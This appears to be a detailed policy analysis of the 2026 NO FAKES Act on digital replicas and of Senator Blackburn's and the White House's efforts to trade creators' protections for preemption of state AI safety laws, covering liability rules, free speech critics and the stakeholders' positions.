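The singer would send YouTube a notice that identified the song and stated in good faith that none of the exceptions applied. To keep its protection from liability, YouTube would have to remove the song as soon as technologically and practically feasible. It would also have to remove later uploads with the same digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file. Because the fingerprint has to be specific enough to tell one work from another, a fan's re-edited version of the song might not match it, and the singer would have to send another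 notice.

The fan could reply with a counter-notice, signed in ink in front of a notary, and would have to agree to be sued in federal court. YouTube could then restore the song after at least 14 days, unless the singer had sued. The singer's label could also sue if it had an exclusive contract with the singer.

A successful plaintiff would recover either a fixed sum or the actual losses plus the defendant's profits from the replica, whichever was greater.

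| Defendant | When it is liable | Fixed damages |
|---|---|---|
| Person who posts a replica | When they know, or avoid learning, that it is unauthorized | $5,000 per work |
| Platform that tries in good faith to follow the removal rules | When it has received notice and doesn't remove the replica | $25,000 per work |
| Platform that makes no such effort | Same | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work |
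| Other company that publishes a replica | When it knows, or avoids learning, that the replica is unauthorized | $25,000 per work |
| Company, other than a platform, that offers a tool built or marketed to copy particular people without permission | When it knows, or avoids learning, what the tool is | $25,000 per product |
| Developer of a general-purpose generator | Not liable for replicas its users publish | None |

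A careless platform would reach the $750,000 maximum after 150 copies or showings of one work, which could take only minutes for a popular fake. The plaintiff could also ask for an injunction, and for punitive damages if the defendant acted with malice or knew it was breaking the law. Labeling the work "made with AI" would not be a defense.

The bill's exceptions cover news and sports reporting, documentaries, biographical works with some fictionalization, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. They don't protect sexually explicit replicas. The biographical exception helps explain why the MPA, which opposed California's likeness bills in 2024, supports this one. Disney praised the bill's "critical speech safeguards for legitimate storytelling."

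### Which state laws would survive

The RIAA exaggerates when it calls the bill "one national rule" in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). The bill would preempt state lawsuits over digital replicas in expressive works, a term it doesn't define but which presumably covers songs and films. But it exempts state laws that existed on January 2, 2025, and state laws of any date on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. The ELVIS Act and the two likeness laws that Newsom signed in September 2024 would therefore survive.

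The NO FAKES Act is more likely to displace newer state laws. SAG-AFTRA lobbied for the New York law on replicas of dead performers that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, and now supports the federal bill, which could displace part of that law. Performers would lose little if the federal right turned out to be as strong as the state one. But states could not create a stronger right to sue in response to a new kind of replica in a song or film.

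The preemption clause does not affect SB 53, the RAISE Act or California's law on training data. On its own, the bill would leave every state safety law in force.

### Why AI and platform companies support it

The companies' statements all come from the sponsors' announcement. They are enthusiastic but rarely mention specific clauses. The last column is an inference from the bill's text.

| Company | Statement in May 2026 | Likely benefit |
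|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "We're all in on our support for the NO FAKES Act" | No liability for users' replicas and no limit on training |
| YouTube | "Proud to stand behind this legislation" | No liability if it follows the removal rules |
| TikTok | "A clear, federal standard" | The same protection, and fewer new state laws |
| IBM | The act "safeguards individuals from unauthorized AI replication" | Little exposure, since it sells mostly to businesses |

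OpenAI's support for the NO FAKES Act is the most revealing because the bill limits developers' liability. A developer could train a model on every recording a singer had made without violating it, because liability begins when someone publishes a replica or offers a tool built to copy particular people. Even if OpenAI knew that some users were making fake songs, it would not be liable merely for supplying the software, while the people who posted the songs and the platforms that kept them online would be liable.

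The demands that OpenAI resists would burden its own business. If courts rejected its fair use defense, it would have to license or replace much of its training data. A duty to test for catastrophic risk could delay a new model even if OpenAI's customers behaved responsibly. OpenAI can therefore support NO FAKES, defend unlicensed training in court and oppose a bill like SB 1047 without contradicting itself. Creators can infer very little from its support for performers' likeness rights about how it will respond to their other demands.

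The bill offers platforms a different bargain. It would count as an intellectual property law, so Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, would not apply to claims under it. YouTube and TikTok would give up that defense but get a clear procedure for avoiding liability. Large platforms already have staff and software for removing copyrighted material, so the new duties would probably burden them less than a small competitor. This fits the pattern Yandle described, in which some supporters of a regulation stand to gain from it. The endorsers Vermillio and Hive also fit the pattern, since they sell software for protecting likenesses or detecting AI-generated content.

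Some creative groups know that the bill doesn't resolve their largest dispute with developers. David Israelite, head of the National Music Publishers' Association, endorsed it but said that creators still needed "protections against unlicensed training." In April 2026, more than 20 artists had come to Washington to lobby for both NO FAKES and the TRAIN Act, the bill on subpoenas for training data, according to *Blackburn, Welch Hold Roundtable with Over 20 Artists* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. OpenAI endorsed NO FAKES but not the TRAIN Act.

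### The free speech objections

Katharine Trendacosta of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged readers to oppose the bill before the committee voted. *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026) argued that the bill would create "another layer of internet censorship" instead of dealing with the real privacy harms of replicas. NetChoice, a technology trade group, also opposed the bill. Its vice president Amy Bos told Roll Call that the bill gave platforms "a dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful posts and that its procedure for contesting removals was unworkable.

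The sponsors reply that the bill exempts parody, news and other protected speech, and that anyone who knowingly sends a false notice would owe at least $25,000. Senator Chris Coons, the lead sponsor, called it a "real compromise." These are real safeguards, and the 2026 version protects speech better than a bill with no way to contest a removal would.

But they don't remove the incentive Bos describes. A platform that leaves up a video risks damages if a court later decides it wasn't parody, but under the bill it owes the maker nothing for removing a lawful parody. It doesn't have to restore the video even after a valid counter-notice. A comedian who mocks a senator a week before an election would have to find a notary and then wait at least two weeks, until after the election. The sponsors could reduce the problem by requiring platforms to restore a post quickly when its maker plausibly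 claims it is satire, although scammers would make the same claim.

The committee made some smaller concessions. Nobody would be liable for a purely coincidental resemblance to a person who is not publicly known or whose likeness has no commercial value. The definition of user uploads no longer covers material that players create inside video games, which narrows the platform rules for game companies.

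### From the committee vote to Cruz's objection

SAG-AFTRA put much more public effort into this bill than into any safety measure since SB 1047. Two days before the committee vote, Fuster (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* that the union's open letter to Congress had more than 16,000 signatures. Sean Astin, the union's president, said, "Unchecked AI can ruin lives." A safety campaign could use the same words, but Astin was asking for a law on replicas.

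The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18, 2026. Donaldson (2026), a summary from the law firm Holland & Knight, calls the vote unanimous, but it was a voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted. Democrat Alex Padilla and Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns at the meeting, mostly about speech. Padilla said the bill had improved substantially but still needed work on the duties of streaming services, game companies and platforms of different sizes. By the time the committee sent the bill to the full Senate on June 24, it had eight Democratic and eight Republican sponsors.

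On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips a recorded vote but lets any one senator stop a bill. Cruz blocked it. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he questioned whether the bill might outlaw satire from The Onion or the AI-generated images and videos that President Trump often shares. Blackburn answered that it threatened no one's speech and targeted online scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is."

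Cruz had supported the bill in committee and told Blackburn he was happy to work with her, so his objection may not be permanent. But he evidently doesn't always let through bills for causes he sympathizes with. The day before his objection, he blocked a separate AI safety bill, weeks after voicing alarm about the risk of extinction.

In early December 2026 the bill had not become law, and there is no sign that either chamber has held a floor vote. Senate leaders could get around a single objection by scheduling debate, which usually requires 60 votes to end, or by attaching the bill to a larger one, such as the preemption package that Blackburn was negotiating with the White House. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce a fifth version.

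### Whether it would set a useful precedent for safety

None of the larger AI safety groups is on the sponsors' list of endorsers, although they have some reason to support the bill. Cheap voice cloning helps scammers, and it could help people impersonate officials during an emergency. Passing a bipartisan law with real penalties would also show that Congress can regulate AI.

Safety advocates could also argue that the bill would establish that people who build dangerous tools are responsible for what those tools do. Companies that offer software built to copy particular people would be liable even if a customer published the replica. Plaintiffs could collect a fixed sum without proving how much they had lost, and companies couldn't avoid liability with a disclaimer.

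For frontier developers, however, the bill sets nearly the opposite precedent. If Congress used the same structure in a law on biological weapons, a company that sold a program designed to create pathogens would be liable, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot that helped someone create one would not. Safety advocates worry most about general-purpose models, whose developers this structure protects. Lawyers for a developer could cite NO FAKES as evidence that Congress had considered who should be liable for the misuse of such models and had chosen the user.

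The analogy is imperfect, because a law about voices doesn't bind Congress on pathogens, and legislators might well treat mass death differently from a fake song. Lawsuits are also a poor remedy for a catastrophe, whatever the liability rule. The bill's scale of damages may be its most useful part for a safety law. A platform that ignores the removal rules can owe 30 times as much per work as one that tries to follow them. A safety law could similarly impose far higher damages for a disaster on a developer that had skipped the tests in its own safety framework.

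### Whether it uses up creators' effort

The other worry is that lobbying for NO FAKES takes up time that SAG-AFTRA's lobbyists could spend on safety. The union's record gives this some support, since it gathered 16,000 signatures for NO FAKES but stayed out of the campaigns for SB 53 and RAISE.

The effort creators put into NO FAKES might not otherwise have gone to AI safety. The artists who lobbied in April chose training data as their other subject, and the music publishers named the same priority. Without NO FAKES, creators would probably turn to the TRAIN Act or their contracts before tests for biological weapons risks.

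Safety advocates may be worse off if the NO FAKES Act keeps stalling than if it becomes law. In California, SAG-AFTRA's leaders kept backing SB 1047 after winning their likeness laws, but when the union had unmet demands, it sat out the next safety bill. Two years in one state are thin evidence, and there are other possible explanations, but the pattern gives safety advocates a reason to hope Congress settles the likeness question soon.

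Creators might also hesitate to criticize a company whose lobbyists were helping them. So far SAG-AFTRA has not hesitated to oppose OpenAI. It endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes a prohibition on superintelligence, while OpenAI was already supporting NO FAKES. In the autumn, when the bill was stalled in the Senate and OpenAI's help was still useful, the union filed its brief supporting the publishers and authors suing the company.

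## The 2026 attempt to trade state AI laws for creators' protections

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who asked the Senate to pass NO FAKES in September 2026, had earlier helped defeat an attempt to block state AI laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz sought a ten-year ban on states enforcing such laws. Raw Story reports that he and Blackburn negotiated a five-year version, but the deal collapsed. According to DHInsights, Blackburn then introduced the amendment to remove the plan, which she said did too little to protect "kids, creators, and conservatives." The Senate adopted her amendment by 99 votes to 1.

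Blackburn represents Tennessee, and she had a reason to block the moratorium because Nashville's music industry still had no federal likeness law. Blocking it also left California free to pass SB 53 a few months later. She would lose that reason if Congress gave musicians their law. In 2026 the White House tried to arrange a trade of creators' protections for limits on state AI laws, with Blackburn leading the negotiations.

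### Two versions of Blackburn's bill

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge those laws and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones, and he asked Congress for a national standard, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*.

That month Senator Marsha Blackburn outlined a bill called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would have given safety advocates federal rules in exchange for state ones. According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, large frontier developers would have had to adopt protocols for catastrophic risk, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The bill would have preempted state rules on how those developers manage catastrophic risk, such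 as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Performers faced a similar exchange, because the bill would also have preempted most state laws on digital replicas.

Blackburn released a 291-page full text on March 18, 2026. The March edition of the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* omits both the catastrophic-risk protocols and the preemption of state catastrophic-risk laws. This is easy to overlook because commentary on the December outline stayed in circulation. For example, National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) reported in January that the bill would preempt state laws on catastrophic risk, which was correct at the time.

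Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) found that the March draft would preempt less than the White House wanted. The draft expressly preserves generally applicable laws, though some of its 17 titles have their own preemption clauses. The title on children's safety, for instance, would displace conflicting state laws but let states adopt stricter protections for minors.

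SB 53 would probably have survived the March draft, although it applies only to AI developers and so falls outside the clause that spares generally applicable laws. When Congress doesn't expressly displace a state law, courts usually strike it down only if companies can't obey both laws or if the state law obstructs the federal one. Publishing a safety framework in California would be unlikely to stop a company from cooperating with federal evaluators.

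That protection was fragile because Blackburn was working with an administration that wanted states out of AI development. "The president asked me to take a shot at drafting this," she said, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). A source told Axios that Blackburn expected to keep negotiating with the White House (*Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda*, 2026).

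### What the March draft offered each side

Blackburn built much of the draft from other senators' bills. The likeness right came from Chris Coons's NO FAKES Act, and the training-data subpoenas came from Peter Welch's TRAIN Act. The federal evaluation program came from a bill by Josh Hawley, and the liability rules came from a Richard Durbin bill that Hawley co-sponsored. As a result, the draft had separate provisions for creators and safety advocates, and few that served both.

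| Provision | What it would do | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Fair use | Declare that unauthorized use of copyrighted works for AI training is not fair use | Rights holders, and creators who own their copyrights |
| NO FAKES Act | Create a federal right against unauthorized digital replicas | Performers and labels |
| TRAIN Act | Let copyright owners subpoena records of the works used in training | Creators and rights holders |
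| Duty of care | Require reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users | Users, especially children |
| Evaluation program | Have the Department of Energy test advanced systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control | Safety advocates |
| Product liability | Let governments and private parties sue over defective AI systems | People harmed by AI, including some creators |

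The fair use provision would have given rights holders by statute what they are asking Judge Stein for in the OpenAI litigation. It also covered models trained on other models' output. According to Latham & Watkins, Blackburn's proposal would have presumed that AI created through distillation or inference contains copyrighted training material unless the developer proved otherwise by "clear and convincing evidence." OpenAI might have had to meet that standard for GPT-6 Astra, which it trained partly on text from its earlier models.

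The evaluation program would have been stronger in one respect than SB 53, which leaves testing to developers. Blackburn would have barred developers from deploying an advanced system until they had complied with the federal program and given evaluators the information they requested. But her office didn't mention any test result that would block a release, so a developer that cooperated might have been able to deploy a system that did badly on the tests.

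The duty of care would have done less for safety advocates than its name suggests. Blackburn's office described it as a duty on AI developers, but Latham & Watkins and Roll Call read it as applying to chatbots. It also concerns harm to users, and most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have used the chatbot that helped create it. Those victims would have to rely on the liability rules.

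### The April list of supporters

*Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office on April 22, 2026, lists four safety groups as supporters of the draft alongside the largest associations of rights holders. The safety groups are Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI, and the AI Policy Network, which is concerned with superintelligence. The RIAA and the MPA, which hadn't backed SB 1047, supported this draft, as did the Authors Guild and the Copyright Alliance.

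Their statements hardly overlap.

| Supporter | What its statement praised |
|---|---|
| AI Policy Network | Federal testing and data on loss of control and weaponization |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Model evaluation, accountability and provisions on jobs |
| Encode | Blackburn's grasp of the national security stakes |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Attention to families and workers, and rules that build public trust |
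| RIAA | A "national rulebook" with protection from unlicensed training and voice clones |
| Authors Guild | Clear, enforceable rules and legal certainty for creators |
| Copyright Alliance | Provisions on the use of copyrighted works in training |
| MPA | Blackburn's commitment to intellectual property and responsible innovation |

None of the four safety groups mentioned copyright, likeness or creators, and none of the four creative bodies mentioned testing, weapons or loss of control. CreativeFuture, which campaigns for the film and television industry, came closest to raising the safety groups' concerns when its chief executive, Ruth Vitale, welcomed both guardrails for the largest AI and social media companies and accountability for the foreseeable harms of their technology.

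Supporters also differed in how firmly they backed the bill. The Authors Guild urged Congress to advance it, and the Nashville songwriters' association called it a "landmark." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI called parts of it "a strong starting point" for negotiation. Encode's Sunny Gandhi said it showed that Congress could "actually grapple with these questions," praising the attempt but not necessarily the text. The MPA said only that it appreciated Blackburn's commitment and looked forward to more work with her, Congress and the administration.

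Blackburn's office compiled the list, and the groups didn't write a joint statement, so each could praise its own part of the bill without promising to defend anyone else's. The list is weaker evidence of an alliance than the voice actors' 2024 letter, which supported both kinds of bill. But it does show that neither side objected to the other's demands strongly enough to stay off the list. The News/Media Alliance could accept federal tests for loss of control, and the AI Policy Network could accept a ban on unlicensed training.

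Only two of the quoted supporters wrote about preemption directly, and neither came from the creative industries or AI safety advocacy. The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, thought the draft handled the subject "with care and thoughtfulness." Mike Davis of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, wanted to "end the 50-state patchwork." The RIAA, which praised the idea of a national rulebook, may have wanted the same.

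SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Musicians are not on the list, though it ends with "and more." SAG-AFTRA was lobbying in Washington that spring. Its president, Sean Astin, told the union's board in late April about a trip there to support NO FAKES and two tax measures, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Spring 2026* (2026).

### The critics of the draft

Technology-policy critics disliked both halves of the bill. Omaar (2026), in *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point*, called it a "mood board" of grievances with Big Tech. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors rapid technological progress, criticized the bill in detail in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026).

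The foundation wanted model testing to stay voluntary and remain with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already worked with frontier developers. Blackburn's draft would have given the Energy Department 90 days and no new money to build a second program. The department could have demanded a developer's code, training data and model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. The foundation warned that foreign spies would try to steal the weights, and noted that hackers had broken into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014.

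This objection is serious for safety advocates too, because a developer can't control a stolen model. But it applies more to handing over copies than to mandatory testing, since Congress could let federal evaluators test a model on the developer's own computers.

On copyright, the foundation argued that the draft would treat any AI output that "derives from" copyrighted works as infringing, whereas courts now ask whether a new work is substantially similar to the original. Since every answer from a language model derives from its training data in some sense, the foundation thought the new wording would make virtually every major model illegal. If that reading is right, the copyright title would have restrained frontier developers far more than the evaluation program. A safety advocate who wants to halt frontier development could therefore have preferred the copyright title to the safety provisions,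 at least until developers bought licenses.

The foundation also thought the TRAIN Act's subpoenas invited abuse, because a copyright owner would need only a good-faith belief that a developer had used the work. But authors can rarely produce better evidence before they see the developer's records.

### What SAG-AFTRA and the MPA endorsed

Two days after Blackburn released her draft, the White House published its own plan, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is a set of recommendations to Congress, and the administration hoped they would become law by the end of the year, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*.

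The administration said it believed that training AI on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws," but that courts should decide. It asked Congress not to do anything that would affect the courts' decision, which ruled out Blackburn's fair use provision. It suggested letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, as long as Congress didn't say when a license was necessary. It also supported a federal law against unauthorized digital replicas.

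The White House wanted to preempt state AI laws much more strictly than Blackburn did. It said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or penalize developers when other people use their models unlawfully. States could keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, decide where companies build data centers and set rules for their own use of AI. The White House didn't name SB 53 or RAISE, but both regulate how companies develop frontier models, so Congress would have displaced them if it had followed this advice.

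Safety advocates would have received almost nothing in exchange. The administration opposed any new federal body to make AI rules. As the nearest substitute, it recommended that national security agencies understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, partly by consulting the developers. It didn't ask Congress to require developers to test models or report incidents.

The Motion Picture Association (MPA) responded the same day with its *MPA Statement on White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, welcomed the framework as a whole, although the statement's title limits it to the section on intellectual property. He commended the administration for leaving training disputes to the courts, praised its support for licensing and called for swift passage of NO FAKES, but didn't mention preemption.

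SAG-AFTRA followed the next week with a statement that "strongly" supported the call for a law on digital replicas, though TheWrap's headline applied the word to the whole framework. The union "welcomed" the framework more generally and its recognition that workers must share in the benefits of AI. It said that licensing should continue and that the union should be free to bargain over terms and revenue shares. It also agreed that courts should settle disputes over unauthorized training "without the need for new legislation." The statement, as TheWrap quoted it, does not mention preemption.

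Both organizations thus accepted the White House's advice that Congress should stay out of the training dispute. For the MPA, this is somewhat inconsistent with its place on Blackburn's list a month later, since her draft would have settled the dispute by statute. The draft also proposed a bright-line rule, while Rivkin had said in March that fair use needs case-by-case analysis and that "bright-line rules" are not appropriate. Most likely, the MPA liked Blackburn and NO FAKES but chose its words in April to avoid endorsing the fair use provision. Its members include Amazon's film and television businesses, and Amazon also trains AI models, so the association has a reason to avoid an absolute rule.

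SAG-AFTRA's position is harder to explain as a matter of principle. A year earlier, the union had sponsored AB 412, a California bill on disclosure of training data. Sponsoring the bill didn't contradict the union's position, because a disclosure law doesn't decide whether training is lawful. But California's existing training-data law, AB 2013, is a state rule about AI development, and if Congress had followed the framework, it might have displaced that law along with SB 53. Creators therefore had something to lose themselves, whether or not they felt any loyalty to safety advocates.

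### The June negotiations

Two attempts at preemption were under way in June. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft. It would preempt for three years state laws on developing AI models. In return, large frontier developers would have to write and carry out risk plans before releasing new models and report critical safety incidents, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

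DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the wording could preempt three state laws on frontier developers, almost certainly including SB 53 and RAISE. If Congress had passed a three-year preemption in late 2026, before RAISE took effect, New York's law would not have applied until late 2029, though developers would have had similar federal duties in the meantime.

Steinhauser, who had praised Blackburn's draft in April, rejected this trade. He said the House framework "does not justify preempting states' ability to pass their own AI safeguards," according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also complained that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI."

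The White House preferred to deal with Blackburn. It offered to support some of her priorities if she accepted preemption of some state AI laws, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*. Her spokesperson said the package would protect "kids, creators, and communities" through the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and age verification. The spokesperson denied that it was "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety."

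The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* reported that Blackburn's package would last three years and require some developers to address risks before releasing models. Both details seem to come from the House draft, since Axios, the source of the story, mentioned them only when describing that bill. Neither the text of the package Blackburn was discussing nor the length of its preemption is public.

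Nobody outside the talks can therefore say exactly which laws the package would have displaced. SB 53 and RAISE were the most likely targets. The White House had said in March that states should not regulate AI development, the House draft put both laws at risk, and Blackburn's December outline would have preempted state rules on catastrophic risk. State laws on children and general consumer protection were safer, since the White House had promised to leave them alone. The older state likeness laws would have stayed in force if the negotiators had kept the NO FAKES exemption for them.

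| Proposal | For creators and rights holders | Federal rules on catastrophic risk | State laws on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's outline, December 2025 | Right to sue over training, likeness right, training-data records | Protocols, reports and evaluation | Preempted |
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Training not fair use, NO FAKES, TRAIN Act | Evaluation and liability | Not expressly preempted |
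| White House framework, March 2026 | Likeness right, optional collective licensing | No testing or reporting duty | Preempted |
| Blackburn's talks, June 2026 | NO FAKES | None that her spokesperson named | Probably preempted, at least in part |

The June package would have given both sides less than they had been offered in March. Blackburn's spokesperson didn't mention the fair use provision, the TRAIN Act or the evaluation program. They may have been among the "other tech-related measures" under discussion, but the White House had already opposed the fair use provision in its framework. The package would still have given a great deal to singers worried mainly about voice cloning but little to novelists worried mainly about AI training on their work, so it threatened to divide creators from one another as well as from safety advocates.

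Axios quoted no creative organization or safety group in its account of the talks. The labels, unions and authors' groups that had endorsed NO FAKES in May presumably still wanted it, but it is unclear whether they would have accepted preemption to get it. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, objected that the bills together "would fundamentally change the internet as we know it." It was concerned about age checks and lawful speech, and The Next Web quoted nothing from the group about SB 53.

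### Why the package failed

Politico's account, relayed by Raw Story, puts much of the blame on Cruz. As chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, he was well placed to help or hinder the package, and he failed to help broker an agreement. In an Oval Office meeting that summer, he told Trump that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate. Cruz had led the previous attempt at preemption, so he can't have been trying to protect state AI laws. He objected to NO FAKES on free speech grounds that autumn, and he may not have wanted Blackburn to write the terms.

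He may also have been right about the votes. The House and Senate disagreed about children's safety, the most popular part of the package. According to Lennett, a House committee had removed the duty of care from the Kids Online Safety Act and widened its preemption of state law, which Blackburn opposed. *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (Miller, 2026) noted that the House had passed its own online child-safety package by mid-July. Axios had predicted in June that the August recess in an election year would make any agreement hard to reach.

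Lawmakers in both parties opposed preemption. In March, more than 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to oppose his interference in state AI laws. The administration had recently tried to stop a Utah bill that would require developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal Trump's December order. Creators and safety advocates had joined the wider campaign against preemption, but there is no sign that either group's opposition stopped the June package.

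### The position in December 2026

Congress had passed neither Blackburn's package nor the House draft by early December. California could still enforce SB 53, and New York was preparing for RAISE. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states had kept passing AI laws despite Trump's order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center still argued that no president or agency could erase those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

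The idea of a national standard survived the midterm elections, in which Democrats did well. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mix of state laws to continue but thinks the election result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The new Congress could therefore offer creators and safety advocates a similar trade in 2027, possibly on better terms.

### Whether anyone accepted the trade

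No creators' body or rights holder is on record as accepting the loss of state safety laws in exchange for its own protections. Those on Blackburn's April list endorsed a draft that didn't expressly contain that exchange. In June the exchange was under discussion, but the public never saw a text, and the package failed before anyone had to endorse or oppose it.

In March, however, SAG-AFTRA and the MPA supported the parts of the White House framework that benefited them, without regard to preemption. The MPA had never backed a safety law, so it was not breaking a commitment. SAG-AFTRA had endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration three weeks earlier, and it also joined the letter against attaching preemption to a defense bill. It could have added one sentence asking Congress to spare state safety laws, but leaving that out helped keep the administration friendly to NO FAKES.

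That is some evidence about the union's priorities, but it is not a betrayal. The framework was a list of recommendations with no legal force, and organizations often comment only on the parts that concern them. The European rights holders who protested against the EU's code of practice did the same. A union that opposed preemption could reasonably have waited for a bill before objecting.

If Blackburn and the White House had published one, the RIAA would probably have supported it, since the group had already praised a national rulebook and badly wanted NO FAKES. SAG-AFTRA's choice is harder to predict, because it would have had to weigh its most important federal bill against a principle it had signed up to but never put much effort into.

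The four safety groups didn't clearly accept a separate deal either. Their statements concern the March draft, not the December outline, which would have traded state laws for federal ones. The March draft also offered creators more than any other proposal that year, so the safety groups weren't abandoning creators. But they did publicly support a senator who was openly working with the White House on a national standard, and they must have known that preemption might return.

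A safety group could defend that choice. A federal program that examined advanced systems before deployment might be worth more than several state laws that rely on developers' own reports. Supporting an early draft is also a normal way to influence later ones. Steinhauser's endorsement in April didn't commit him to accept preemption in June. He objected to the terms of the trade but left open the possibility that a stronger federal law would justify preemption.

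The other three groups' views on the June package are not on record. They had the weaker position in those talks because Blackburn needed NO FAKES for Nashville and the Kids Online Safety Act for parents, while the evaluation program was Hawley's idea and had no similar group of supporters in Tennessee. A creators' organization could have helped by telling Blackburn that it also valued the testing provisions, but none of the creative groups on her April list had mentioned them.
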